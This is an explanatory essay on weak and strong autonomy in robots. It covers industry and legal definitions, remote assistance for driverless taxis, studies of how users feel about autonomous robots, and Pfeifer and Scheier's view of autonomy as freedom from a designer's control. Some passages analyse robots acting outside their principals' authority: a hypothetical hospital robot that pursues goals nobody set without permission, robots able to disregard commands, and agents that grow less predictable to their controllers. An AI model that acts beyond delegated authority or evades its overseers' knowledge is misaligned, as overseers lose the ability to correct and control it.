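# Weak and strong autonomy in robots: independence from control and the right to make and carry out choices

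## What do people mean when they call a robot autonomous?

People call a robot autonomous when it senses its surroundings and acts in them without a person directing each movement. Robot vacuum cleaners, self-driving cars, camera drones that follow their owners and delivery robots on pavements are all called autonomous. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines robot autonomy as the capacity to perceive an environment and act in pursuit of objectives "without direct external guidance", particularly from human operators. This definition doesn't specify where the objectives come from.

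"Autonomous" also has an older, more demanding sense. It comes from the Greek *autos*, "self", and *nomos*, "law", and philosophers have mostly applied it to people who govern themselves. A courier who drives all night without a call from the office works independently, but the office chose the parcel and the address. A courier who governed herself would also have a say in whether to carry parcels at all.

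People use "autonomous" in two senses. Weak autonomy is operating without outside intervention to pursue goals that someone else has set. Strong autonomy is making one's own choices, including the choice of goals, and having the authority to carry them out. Roboticists usually mean something like weak autonomy, while philosophers and some roboticists require something like strong autonomy.

### How a robot senses, decides and acts

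Gammelli and colleagues describe an autonomous robot as working in a cycle of seeing, thinking and acting. Cameras, laser scanners and motor sensors supply raw data, which software uses to work out what is nearby and where. The robot combines these observations over time to estimate its own position and surroundings, then uses that estimate to select a behaviour that serves its task. It turns the behaviour into a path and the path into motor commands, which it keeps correcting as the motors and the floor differ from what the plan assumed. Its movement changes what the sensors pick up, and the cycle starts again. In *Robot Companions*, Kernbach (2012) calls this loop of sensing, computing and actuating the "autonomy cycle".

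In a real robot, the parts of the cycle run at the same time but at different speeds. In the textbook's example of a four-rotor drone, software may look for objects in about 30 camera frames a second but update the map of the surroundings only twice a second. A planner revises the route ten times a second, and the flight controller adjusts the rotors about 200 times a second. In many newer robots, one trained network covers several of these stages with no clear border between them, though the robot must still do all three jobs in some form.

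"Deciding", in this description, means computing one option out of several, and automatic machines do a good deal of that too. A welding robot in a car factory uses feedback to correct its own motors, but engineers have arranged its workspace to keep out anything unexpected, and they have usually foreseen any remaining variation and programmed a response. An autonomous robot works under weaker assumptions about its surroundings and has to generate courses of action that nobody specified in advance.

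*Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) places machines on a continuous scale from pure automation of repetitive tasks to complete autonomy. It also distinguishes autonomy, which covers what needs doing, when and where, from control, which is how the machine does it. In the paper's example, a robot vacuum cleaner can vacuum like any other, and its autonomous part is what replaces the owner's direction about when and where to do it.

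### Designers, operators and users

People can have three different roles with a robot. The designer builds, programs or trains it before anyone puts it to use. The operator directs, supervises or helps it while it is working. The user is the person its work serves, and can also be the operator.

The designer works at design time and the operator at runtime, when the robot is working. Much of the confusion about autonomy comes from failing to distinguish these periods. A robot can go for weeks without a word from an operator while everything it does follows from choices its designer made a year earlier. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) points out that a "fully autonomous" household robot follows a manufacturer's program that the user has no control over. Some roboticists therefore want autonomy to include independence from the designer as well. Among them are Rolf Pfeifer and Christian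 Scheier, who define autonomy as independence of control.

An intervention is an outside act, while the robot is operating, that replaces or corrects something the robot was meant to do itself. Giving a robot orders is not an intervention if the robot was never meant to find its own tasks. Operators can take more or less control when they intervene. In teleoperation, a person at a distance controls the robot's movements directly. In remote assistance, the person answers a question from the robot or suggests an action, and the robot controls its own movements.

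### A hospital delivery robot in three versions

Imagine a cabinet on wheels that carries medicines, samples and linen around a hospital.

Version 1 takes its orders from staff. A nurse tells it to bring a drug from the pharmacy to the fourth floor, and it picks its own route, avoids the beds and visitors in the corridor, and drives to a charger when its battery runs low. When it gets stuck, it calls a remote worker, who looks through its camera and suggests a way round. Robots like this do get stuck, and *Guide robots' acceptance in organizations* reports that users and managers complained of lost network connections, freezes and navigation failures in the guide robots they worked with.

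Version 2 also chooses which deliveries to make from the requests that staff post, and it may leave some undone. It still works towards a goal the hospital set, such as keeping the wards supplied.

Version 3 adopts goals that no designer programmed and no operator ordered, and it acts on them without asking anyone's permission. One night, for example, it begins to gather abandoned wheelchairs and line them up outside the chapel.

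The three versions differ in how far the robot's choices extend from means to ends. An end is what one is trying to bring about, a means is a way of bringing it about, and goal-setting is producing or changing ends. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) divides a person's dealings with a computer more finely, into seven stages: establishing a goal, forming an intention, specifying a plan, executing it, perceiving the result, interpreting it, and judging it against the goal. The paper cites a classification by Lewis, in which an agent that takes over everything except the goal and the intention is *semi-autonomous*. Version 1 fits that description reasonably well, though most roboticists would readily call it autonomous.

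Version 2 is harder to classify, because the same task can be both an end and a means. Fetching linen for the third floor is the goal of a single trip, but it is also a means of supplying the wards. As long as someone else set the wider goal, version 2 has more room for choice than version 1 but is still weakly autonomous.

Version 3 meets one of the two conditions for strong autonomy, because it sets goals. The other condition is authority. Versions 1 and 2 have delegated authority, because the hospital has given them permission to ride the lifts and enter the wards, and can withdraw it. Nobody has given version 3 permission to move wheelchairs. It can carry out its choices, but that does not settle whether it has any right to.

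### "Weak" and "strong" in three sources

Writers use the terms "weak autonomy" and "strong autonomy" in different ways. The computer scientists Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, write about software agents, programs that pursue goals on their own or on someone's behalf. On what they call the weak view, autonomy is independence, so an agent is more autonomous the less it relies on others to reach its goals. On the strong view, which they prefer, an agent is autonomous if it generates its own goals, an ability it either has or lacks. Such an agent may need a great deal of help to reach those goals without being any less autonomous.

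According to *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Yamada, 2025), a weakly autonomous system chooses its own means to goals that come from outside, whereas a strongly autonomous one sets its own goals and values and can revise both. Yamada treats autonomy as a continuous spectrum between these two abilities, while Luck and colleagues treat it as something a system either has or lacks.

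Kernbach, a roboticist who works on swarms, uses the same words differently. A robot has strong autonomy when it does its own sensing, computing and acting. It has "soft or weak" autonomy when it shares some of that work with other robots or a central computer, and so depends on them when making decisions. The distinction doesn't depend on where the robot's goals come from.

The same robot can therefore be strongly autonomous by one definition and weakly autonomous by another. Version 1, with all its sensors and processors on board, is strongly autonomous by Kernbach's test, at least until it calls for help. By Yamada's test it is weakly autonomous, because the nurse chose the destination. If version 3 did its processing on a server in the hospital basement, it would be weakly autonomous by Kernbach's test and strongly autonomous by Yamada's. Yamada's distinction is the closest to the one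 defined above, but it has no condition of authority. Luck and colleagues come a little closer to such a condition by including the ability to exercise one's will, though having that ability is different from having permission to use it.

### What researchers mean in practice

The best evidence on ordinary usage comes from Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*. They searched two conferences and two journals on human-robot interaction for every item up to July 2023 with a word beginning "auton-" in its title, abstract or keywords. They excluded 262 short or informal items, which left 500 research papers. Four annotators discussed 40 of these until they agreed on how to classify them. One annotator then read each of the remaining 460 and consulted the others when a case was unclear.

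Of the 500 papers, 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous vehicle", without explaining it. Another 16 mentioned robot autonomy only when summarising earlier work, and 11 were about human autonomy. Of the remaining 235 papers, 98 stated a definition and 137 implied one that the reviewers had to infer.

In 178 of the 235 papers, about three quarters, autonomy meant the absence of a human operator. Kim and colleagues suspect that the word meant the same in the papers that used it without explaining it, if it had any clear meaning there. If so, autonomy means the absence of an operator in more than four in five of the 500 papers.

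The field may inflate the figure. Researchers in human-robot interaction often run "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which a hidden person controls a robot that seems to act by itself, so they have a practical reason to state whether anyone was at the controls. A survey of journals on motion planning or philosophy might find a different mix. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of robots that use large language models, still places autonomy on a single scale, from teleoperation through semi-autonomy to full autonomy.

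Kim and colleagues think a single line is not enough to describe robot autonomy. They divide theories of human autonomy into those about independence (freedom from external control) and those about self-determination (direct internal control over one's actions, choices and identity). They derive six forms of robot autonomy from these theories and their 500 papers. A paper could fall under several forms, so the counts add up to more than 235.

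Operational autonomy, the form found in the 178 papers, is the degree to which a robot works without involvement from human operators at runtime. A robot vacuum cleaner that cleans a room alone has a lot of it, and a teleoperated robot has almost none.

Intentional autonomy is the degree to which the robot itself takes part at runtime in a goal-directed way. Kim and colleagues require only that the robot have an internal representation of its goal that keeps it working toward that goal. A robot that wanders at random without an operator has full operational autonomy but no intentional autonomy. Only three papers used the word this way.

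In 49 papers, shared autonomy is the degree to which the operator and the robot both take part intentionally. They may act at the same time, as when a person sets the speed and direction of a robot arm that makes the movements itself, or they may take turns, as Version 1 and its remote worker do.

Non-deterministic autonomy (18 papers) is the degree to which a robot's behaviour is left unspecified at design time, before the robot starts. A robot with the instructions "forward one metre, turn left" has little of it, while one that is given a destination and finds its own way has a lot. Kim and colleagues say they do not know how to measure it. One could count the conditional statements in the code, but however many there are, the program still determines what the robot does in any given situation.

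In 34 papers, cognitive autonomy is the degree to which the robot takes cognitive action, such as reasoning, learning and making decisions. It includes moral autonomy, the use of moral reasoning to select actions, and decisional autonomy, the ability to make and weigh decisions. Only one paper in the review used an extreme case of decisional autonomy, the ability to disregard a human command. In four papers, physical autonomy is the degree to which the robot takes physical action. A cage reduces a robot's physical autonomy, and the ability to recharge itself increases it.

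These forms of autonomy can vary separately. In models that place autonomy on a single scale, if the human does 90 per cent of the work, the robot does the other 10. Kim and colleagues give the counter-example of a drone swarm, in which the robots actively pursue goals while a human operator is also heavily involved. A robot can also pursue its goal persistently at runtime even though its designer fixed every step beforehand, which gives it high intentional autonomy and low non-deterministic autonomy.

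Strong autonomy is not one of the six types. Intentional autonomy seems closest, since Kim and colleagues connect it with goals that are internal to the robot and not imposed from outside. But their example of a robot with a lot of it is one that plays a game to win, an aim its designers supplied. They also list setting goals as one of several mental abilities under cognitive autonomy. By these definitions, version 1 already has a lot of intentional autonomy, because it holds its destination as a target and steers towards it. The taxonomy has no separate category for what sets version 3 apart.

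### Does autonomy make people trust a robot more?

Kim and colleagues use their taxonomy to explain two findings that appear to conflict. One study they cite found that people trust a robot more when it is more autonomous, and another found that they trust it less. They say the studies can both be right because they refer to different forms of autonomy. The first seems to them to concern operational autonomy (the level of human intervention), and the second cognitive autonomy (the robot's mental capabilities).

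The studies fit this answer only loosely. In the favourable one, forty people exercised with a small humanoid robot. For half of them, the robot chose the exercises and learned their preferences, while the other half chose for themselves. On a questionnaire about trust in a working partnership, the robot that chose the exercises scored 2.8 on average and the other 1.99. Yet in both conditions a hidden experimenter typed in what participants said and steered the robot back into position, so neither robot was free of an operator. The conditions differed in who chose the exercises, which is close to the decisional autonomy that Kim and colleagues classify under cognition. The unfavourable result comes from a field study in a busy train station, where researchers asked passers-by about a box-shaped cleaning robot and heard worries about collisions and lost jobs. A long session with a robot coach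 differs in many ways from a chance encounter with a cleaning robot in a crowd.

The explanation may still be correct, and it is useful even unconfirmed because it removes the apparent contradiction. To confirm it, someone would have to vary the forms one at a time with the same robot and task.

Part of the conflict may also lie within each person. *Robocalypse?* (Stapels and Eyssel, 2022) found that students were ambivalent about autonomous robots, hoping for usefulness and company but fearing for their privacy and their own autonomy. An experiment on robot grasping by Collier and colleagues, cited in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, found that higher robot autonomy improved task performance but lowered users' sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who acts. A nurse might similarly rely on version 2 to keep her ward supplied but resent that she can no longer tell it what to bring first.

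## When does a robot operate without outside intervention?

Whether a robot operates without outside intervention depends on who must not intervene, for how long, and during which task. Engineers and lawmakers have answered these questions differently and left some open.

### Three current definitions

*Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), standard 8373 of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), supplies the terms used in international robot standards. It defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". The definition excludes only human intervention, so a robot is no less autonomous when a fleet computer sends it round a blocked corridor. The robot has to work without human intervention only on tasks that somebody meant it to do. ISO sets no minimum time, so presumably it has to do so for as long as the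 task lasts. A machine that plays back a fixed sequence without checking anything is not autonomous, however long it runs alone, because it does not respond to its current state and sensing.

ISO also defines the operator as the person designated to start, monitor and stop the robot's operation. If these acts counted as human intervention, no robot with an operator could be autonomous, so ISO presumably does not count them.

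The December 2025 draft revision of ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* keeps the definition of autonomy and describes several operating modes. In autonomous mode, a robot carries out its "assigned mission without direct human intervention". ISO's example is a service robot waiting for a command, so a robot can be in autonomous mode while it stands idle. In semi-autonomous mode, a person's manual inputs and the robot's program together determine its motion. The person can override the program to steer, and the program can override those inputs to avoid a collision.

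The textbook definition by Gammelli and colleagues rules out "direct external guidance". "External" covers more than humans, so the fleet computer's instructions might count against the robot's autonomy. "Guidance" is narrower than "intervention", because plugging in a robot's charger is an intervention but not guidance. They don't say how long the robot must operate without guidance either, but they write that autonomous robots cannot rely on continuous human supervision to resolve every contingency. This rules out constant help but allows occasional help. In their definition, the task is whatever serves the robot's "objectives".

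The European Union's AI Act covers software as well as robots, but only systems that meet its definition of an AI system. Article 3(1) describes such a system as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain this phrase with recital 12 of the Act, which requires "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and an ability to operate without human intervention. Neither text specifies a task that the system must be able to do without intervention, or how long it must be able to operate that way.

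The European Commission's guidelines require little autonomy, excluding only systems designed to work solely with full manual human involvement. A program that needs a person to enter its inputs still qualifies if it produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. Supervising a system or delegating work to it is indirect human involvement and does not disqualify it. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means.

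The definitions agree about the least autonomous machines. ISO classes a teleoperated arm as a "robotic device" that lacks some characteristic of a robot. The Commission would also exclude such an arm if it had only manual controls. The definitions differ over machines that do much of the work with some help, including most robots that people now call autonomous.

All three definitions describe an ability, which a robot can have without using. A delivery robot can be able to work alone even while an engineer walks behind it with a hand on the stop button. Another robot may get through a night without help only because the corridors were empty. A shift without intervention is therefore some evidence of autonomy, but not proof. Kim and colleagues' operational autonomy, by contrast, depends on how much operators are actually involved.

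### From a charging cable to a joystick

Not everything people contribute to a robot's work is an intervention. Version 1 of the hospital robot, which takes its orders from nurses, drives to its charger by itself, but an electrician had to install the charger and the hospital pays for the electricity. When the task is a single delivery, these contributions don't replace anything the robot was meant to do. But a robot that has to keep a ward supplied for a month depends on a porter for that task if it waits for him to plug it in every evening.

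A robot that freezes halfway through a delivery and needs a person to restart it has not completed that delivery without human intervention, though it may have worked alone before and after. The person who presses the button does no part of the delivery, but it would have ended there without her.

A supervisor who watches the robot and can stop it hasn't intervened until she stops it. But if the robot has to wait for her approval before it acts, it can't finish the job without her, even if it did all the planning.

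Remote assistance varies in how much of the robot's own work it replaces. A person may only tell the robot that the corridor ahead is closed, or may do some of the planning by suggesting a path round the obstruction. Teleoperation replaces the most. In one common method, which ISO calls leader-follower control, the robot reproduces the motion of a device that the operator moves.

An answer or a suggested path is an intervention only if the robot was meant to manage without it. A designer could exploit this by declaring that a robot is meant to call for help whenever it gets stuck. None of that help would count as an intervention, so the robot would be fully autonomous however often it called. To prevent this, one has to specify the task first, for example "carry this drug from the pharmacy to the fourth floor". Any runtime help the robot needs to complete that task then counts as an intervention,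 whether or not the designer planned for it.

### Intervention and interaction

A robot can deal with people all day without anyone intervening in its work. In *An extended framework for characterizing social robots*, Baraka, Alves-Oliveira and Ribeiro (2019) define autonomy as the extent to which a robot can operate in its tasks "without external intervention", and note that they chose "intervention" as opposed to "interaction". A social robot's job is to interact with people, and a more capable one can hold longer and more natural conversations. It therefore doesn't fit older scales from automation and teleoperation, which assume that a more autonomous machine needs less contact with humans.

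Suppose one robot receptionist talks to 300 visitors a day and composes its own answers, while another talks to ten and a hidden operator types what it says. The first interacts with people far more, but operates with far less outside intervention.

It is harder to say whether teaching a robot counts as outside intervention. Baraka and colleagues want the concept of autonomy to take account of robots that learn from people, for instance from demonstrations or corrections. Someone who corrects a robot's grip on a cup is teaching it, as the designer planned, but is also keeping it from dropping the cup. The correction is best treated as an intervention in the current task, even if it makes the robot less dependent on people later.

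Their definition covers tasks that the robot was designed for "or that it creates for itself", so a robot can be autonomous by this definition without ever creating its own tasks.

### Autonomous at what, and where?

A robot can work without intervention in one task and need constant help in another. The University of Queensland law school's explainer *Autonomy* (2020) uses the example of an aircraft. A simple autopilot holds course and altitude, a better one plots a route round obstacles, and some systems can land the plane, but people still have to handle refuelling and take-off. There is no clear point at which the aircraft as a whole becomes autonomous, although people could agree on a list of functions it must perform alone.

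A person and a robot can also share a single task. Baraka and colleagues mention semi-autonomous robots whose perception is entirely under human control. A person identifies the objects around the robot, and the robot carries out the rest of the task.

Whether a robot needs help depends as much on its surroundings as on its task. If the hospital moved version 1 from its usual wards to a building site, the robot would need help within minutes, even with the same software. Engineers often arrange a workspace to suit the robot, as they do for Gammelli and colleagues' welding robot. A robot's record of working alone may therefore depend largely on the building it works in.

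The Queensland explainer adds that autonomy is always autonomy from someone or something. A complete statement of weak autonomy would specify the robot, the task, the conditions, and the person who does not intervene. Advertisements usually leave out most of these details.

### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

Companies that run driverless taxis employ people who help the cars from a distance. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. Interiano (2026) replied for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, in *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information*. The senator's website has the other companies' letters in the same file. All seven companies have an interest in making their vehicles seem independent of the helpers, but several of the letters are specific about who does what.

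At Waymo, the largest of the taxi services described in the letters, a car's driving software sends a request to a pool of human agents when it encounters an ambiguous situation. None of the agents has been watching that car. An agent supplies a fact or suggests a path, which the software can use or reject. According to Waymo's letter, the software keeps driving while it waits and resolves the great majority of its requests before an agent answers. In one example, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

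If a Motional car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends an agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get past a blockage. The software then checks the surroundings again and doesn't proceed if it detects an object in the way. May Mobility's agents also approve or suggest manoeuvres, and the company's software can reject, adjust or delay them.

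Tesla gives its staff more power. According to Tesla's letter, they can change a car's path or destination, nudge it forwards or backwards, reboot its systems and, as a last resort, drive it themselves. They can take over only when the car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 miles an hour, and the software must grant them access and limits them to 10 miles an hour. This is teleoperation, because a person decides how the car moves while driving it. Waymo has a more limited tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road, at 2 miles an hour and fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

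In ordinary operation, either the car or the agent proposes an action, and the car decides whether to carry it out. How useful this power to refuse is depends on what the car can check. It can refuse a path when its own sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is less able to judge the answer to a question that its software could not settle. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the letters, cites a case investigated by the US National Transportation Safety Board in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

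All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, but Waymo's figures allow a rough upper limit on the time its agents spend helping. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 vehicles that gave over 400,000 rides a week. That amounts to about 11,800 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes per ride, even if the agents never pause, so they cannot be driving the cars. They could still help several times on every ride, because an exchange typically lasts only seconds, by Waymo's account.

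In 2022, about 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and by March 2026 that share had fallen to about 6 per cent. Motional doesn't give the total number of interactions, so the percentages don't show whether it rose or fell. The company attributes the drop in share to better lane changing and avoidance. It also uses plans that people have reviewed as training data, so that help given now can reduce the need for help later.

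The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. The companies reply that the software performs the whole "dynamic driving task", the industry's term for the moment-to-moment work of driving. The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. An agent who suggests a way round a fallen tree neither steers nor brakes, so she intervenes in getting the passenger to the airport but not in the dynamic driving task. If the connection fails when a car needs help, the software is designed to bring it to a safe stop, which protects the passenger but doesn't complete the journey. The cars are probably close to autonomous in driving safely and less so in completing journeys, but we can't tell how much less without the undisclosed numbers.

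### Teleoperation behind home humanoids

Some companies have planned to give remote workers a larger role in operating home robots. *Preserving Sense of Agency*, a 2025 study, noted that companies were promising to put teleoperated robots in households within a year, and cited press coverage that included an article on home humanoids. The researchers described such a service to their participants, using the Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm, as the example. The work would be divided between the robot and the remote worker in the same way if the robot were a humanoid.

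In this service, the owner schedules a task with a professional operator, who controls the robot remotely and so decides how it moves. The robot itself does not refuse anything. The owner can decline to schedule a task, but the operator can log in whenever the robot is on, and the only way to turn it off is a switch on its body, which an owner who has gone out can't reach. The robot needs outside help the whole time it is working, because the operator makes all of its decisions.

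This is the researchers' sketch of a service, not a record of how any company's humanoid performs. A real product may do some chores alone and hand others to an operator. ISO's draft allows for this, since a mobile robot can have a means of remote control in addition to autonomous operation. One would then have to ask of each chore whether the robot does it without outside intervention. Finding out how often a particular humanoid needed its operator would require its maker's logs.

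A humanoid robot that folds laundry on its own can look the same to its owner as one that an operator controls from another city. The owner doesn't have to intervene in either case. The second robot is independent of its owner but not of its operator, so it is not weakly autonomous.

### How much control do users want?

In the same study, the researchers examined what this difference means to the people who would live with the robot. They recruited 21 people aged 18 to 34 at an American university, 18 of them women, and showed them a 90-second video of the Stretch at work in homes. They then described four versions of the robot. The fully autonomous version took commands, but could also start chores when it perceived a need. The second version learned chores from its user's demonstrations. A professional controlled the third from a distance, and the user controlled the fourth.

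For each version, participants answered six questions about their sense of agency, covering matters such as control, predictability and responsibility, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the averages. It gives these predictions for a user who has not expressed trust in third parties:

| Version of the robot | Who programs or controls it | Predicted sense of agency |
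|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | The manufacturer programs it | 1.5 |
| Taught by demonstration | The user programs it | 2.5 |
| Remotely operated | A professional controls it | 1.4 |
| User-controlled | The user controls it | 3.4 |

Autonomous action lowered participants' sense of agency by about 0.9 points compared with controlling the robot themselves. When a third party was involved, autonomy made almost no difference. Participants felt about as little agency with a robot that ran a manufacturer's program as with one that a stranger operated remotely. Trust in the third party added 1.25 points, which would make the sense of agency with the remotely operated robot equal to that with the robot the user had taught.

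Participants also ranked the four versions for eight household tasks. The researchers left two tasks out of the analysis because participants found them confusing or made different assumptions about them. For watering plants and fetching the mail, participants favoured the two versions that act autonomously. For feeding a dog or playing a board game with an ill mother, they most often put the user-controlled robot first. They disagreed about which version should come next, and 43 per cent preferred the robot they had taught over the one a professional operated. For fetching medicine or preparing a snack for a child with allergies, they overwhelmingly chose to control the robot themselves and put the fully autonomous version last.

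The 43 per cent figure represents nine of the 21 participants. The participants were young, mostly women and mostly college-educated, and they rated robots from descriptions without using one. The study can't establish what older or disabled users would want, though they are among the people such robots are supposed to help. It does give some reason to doubt that users object to autonomous action as such, because many participants accepted a robot that acted alone if they had taught it and little could go wrong.

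### A perfect year without an end of its own

Suppose version 1 of the hospital robot improves until it never gets stuck. It finds its way round every trolley, recovers from its own faults and recharges itself at night. The remote worker gets no calls for a year. By the ISO, textbook and AI Act definitions, the robot's autonomy in hospital deliveries is about as complete as it could be.

In that year the robot chose none of its goals. A nurse picked every destination, and the robot worked out how to get there. Better navigation ended its calls for help, but further improvements in navigation would not lead it to consider whether the drug should go to the fourth floor. Version 3, which adopts its own goals, might call the remote worker every ten minutes to free a jammed wheelchair. It would score lower on every definition in this section, even though it had decided for itself to line up the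 wheelchairs.

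## What does it mean to be independent of the designer's control?

Version 1 of the hospital robot was independent of its remote operators during its year without a call for help, but not of its designer, who had decided before it entered the building how it would respond to a full lift or a blocked corridor. Someone who knew the program well could have predicted most of what the robot did that year, and could have rerouted it by parking a trolley in the right place.

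Pfeifer and Scheier (1999), in the chapter *Embodied Cognitive Science* of their textbook *Understanding Intelligence*, define autonomy as "freedom from external control", where the controller can be a designer as well as an operator. In their account, autonomy comes in degrees, and how much a robot has depends on who is trying to control it and what that person knows.

### The Fungus Eater

Their model of an autonomous agent comes from the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda. Toda thought psychologists should study whole creatures, even simple ones, that had to cope on their own, instead of testing memory or perception in isolation. In 1961 he imagined the "Solitary Fungus Eater", a robot sent to a distant planet to collect uranium ore. It runs on a fungus that grows there. Everything it does, including thinking, uses up fungus, and it dies if its store runs out. Pfeifer (1994), in *The “Fungus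 Eater Approach” to Emotion*, named a series of experimental robots after it.

Pfeifer and Scheier derive most of the robot's properties from its distance from Earth. Nobody can steer it from there, so it has to be autonomous. It has to be situated, meaning that it learns about its surroundings only by acting in them and using its own sensors. It also has to be self-sufficient, able to sustain itself over long periods, because nobody will change its batteries.

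A self-sufficient robot must find energy and also avoid "irrecoverable deficits". In one of their examples, a robot collects empty drink cans in an office and can't collect any while it charges. If it charges for too long, so many cans pile up that it could never clear them, even by working every spare minute.

The Fungus Eater was still sent by someone to collect ore. Wawerla's (2010) doctoral thesis, *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, redefines Toda's problem for real machines and includes an entrepreneur who pays for the robot, which exists only to do the entrepreneur's task. Wawerla also found a flaw in Toda's version, where the robot can store unlimited fungus. It could gather all the fungus first and then mine until the end, making only one decision in its life. A robot with limited storage has to keep choosing between fuel and ore.

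Even then, the Fungus Eater chooses only how to get the ore. It has a great deal of weak autonomy, but it doesn't choose its purpose on the planet.

### Leading a horse to water

According to Pfeifer and Scheier, no agent is completely autonomous, because every agent depends on something it can't control. They distinguish dependence on the environment from dependence on other agents, since another agent may want something done. A horse depends on its environment and can die in a drought, but it also depends on its rider, who wants it to do things. The rider can lead the horse to water but can't make it drink, so the horse has some autonomy relative to him even though it relies on him for other things.

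On this account, control is limited by what the controller doesn't know. Parents have more influence over a child whose thoughts and feelings they understand well. Parents who knew how a child would react to every possible event could produce any behaviour they liked by arranging the consequences. Real parents can't do this, because children have experiences that their parents never see.

The general argument concerns two agents, A and B, where A wants to control B. What B does next depends on its internal state and on what happens to it. If A knows that state and the laws by which outside events change it, A can work out which event would put B into the state A wants, and so can control B completely. The less A knows about B's state, the less A can control B, and the more autonomous B is relative to A.

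Autonomy in this sense is a relationship between A and B, so the same robot can have a lot of it relative to one person and little relative to another. For example, a night porter who has followed version 1 around for a month may be able to predict it better than the designer can.

### What makes a robot harder to control

Pfeifer and Scheier think self-sufficiency makes a robot more autonomous because nobody can then control it through its energy supply. This is sensible, but a hospital that can cut off a robot's power has some control over it even if no one there understands the robot. Their account therefore contains two measures of autonomy, how little B depends on others and how little others know about B. The formula about A's knowledge covers only the second.

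Situatedness matters mainly because it makes learning possible. A situated robot that always gives the same response to the same sensor reading remains predictable. If it can also learn, it builds up a history that nobody else has access to. It may then react differently when it meets a familiar situation again, so the designer's knowledge of it goes out of date. Pfeifer and Scheier conclude that anyone building autonomous agents must give them the ability to learn.

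Artificial evolution further reduces the designer's direct control. A computer generates many variants of a robot's controller, tests them, keeps the better ones and varies those again. The designer decides how to run the process but doesn't write the resulting controller and may not understand it. Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, describes experiments by Cliff, Harvey and Husbands on simulated insect-like robots with eyes and whiskers. When a robot didn't need its whiskers for the task, its network sometimes lost its connections to them, and the spare units came to be used for vision. On very simple tasks, one of the two eyes could also lose its connections.

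But learning doesn't always free a robot from its designer. In an earlier paper on design principles for such robots, Pfeifer pointed out that a network trained on labelled examples can only combine categories the designer gave it. Even when a network forms its own groups from unlabelled patterns, someone has selected those patterns. Learning can also make a robot easier to predict. Suppose version 1 wanders until it discovers the shortest route to the pharmacy and then always takes it. The designer can find that route on a floor plan, and so can predict the robot's path better after it has learned than before.

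### McFarland on self-sufficiency and autonomy

David McFarland, who studied decision-making in animals and robots, had already connected autonomy with a controller's ignorance. In a 1994 paper quoted by Wawerla, he wrote that an autonomous agent needs some degree of motivation and cognition, organised so that "an outside agent cannot obtain sufficient knowledge to control the autonomous agent". Pfeifer and Scheier make a similar claim, but they turn McFarland's yes-or-no condition into a matter of degree. They also do not require the controller's ignorance to result from the agent's own motivation and cognition.

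Following McFarland, Wawerla distinguishes autonomy from self-sufficiency. Roboticists often treat the two as one under the name "energy autonomy". A solar-powered robot in the Arctic summer is trivially self-sufficient because the sun never sets. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity were self-sufficient because they collected their own solar energy, but they were not very autonomous because, in Wawerla's description, they moved only when mission control in California told them to.

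Wawerla thinks the dependence holds in the other direction, so that a robot can't be highly autonomous without being self-sufficient, because whoever refuels it has some control over it. This seems too strict. The horse in Pfeifer and Scheier's example relies on its rider but still refuses to drink. Needing someone's help gives that person a way to apply pressure, but they gain control only if they apply it and it works.

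### The designer's uncertainty in numbers

Pfeifer and Scheier write that B's autonomy is "inversely proportional" to A's knowledge, and add that they mean this qualitatively. Numbers can illustrate the idea, though they don't come from the textbook.

We can measure uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. With *n* equally likely possibilities, the uncertainty is log₂ *n* bits.

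Suppose the designer knows version 1's program and current state completely. That leaves one possibility, so the uncertainty is log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and the robot has no autonomy relative to the designer. The robot then spends a month on the wards and learns to wait in one of eight places between deliveries. The designer hasn't watched and considers all eight equally likely, so the uncertainty is now log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The designer then reads some logs and rules out six of the places, which reduces the uncertainty to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The porter who has seen where the robot waits has 0 bits of uncertainty throughout.

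In this example, the designer's uncertainty is 3 bits minus the information gained from the logs, so it falls linearly as knowledge rises. If it were inversely proportional to knowledge, the robot would have infinite autonomy relative to someone who knew nothing.

The initial figure of 0 bits overstates the designer's knowledge, because a robot's movement depends on more than its program. Pfeifer argues in *Robotics and Emotion* (Pfeifer, Ishiguro and colleagues, 2012) that the shape and materials of a soft-bodied robot do part of the work normally expected of a controller. The controller and the thing it controls are therefore not clearly separate. Someone who had memorised such a robot's program would still not know everything that determined how it moved.

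Writers on measurement have proposed more careful uses of information theory, but the simple version is enough to show where the account has problems.

### Dice and inspections

If the designer replaces the learned habit with an eight-sided die, the robot rolls it before each wait and goes to the place with that number. The designer is again 3 bits uncertain about where the robot will go, and reading the logs won't help, because past rolls don't help predict the next one. This robot doesn't govern itself any better than the one that learned, since the die is as likely to send it to a flooded corridor as to a dry one. But it would count as more securely autonomous if the designer's uncertainty were all that mattered.

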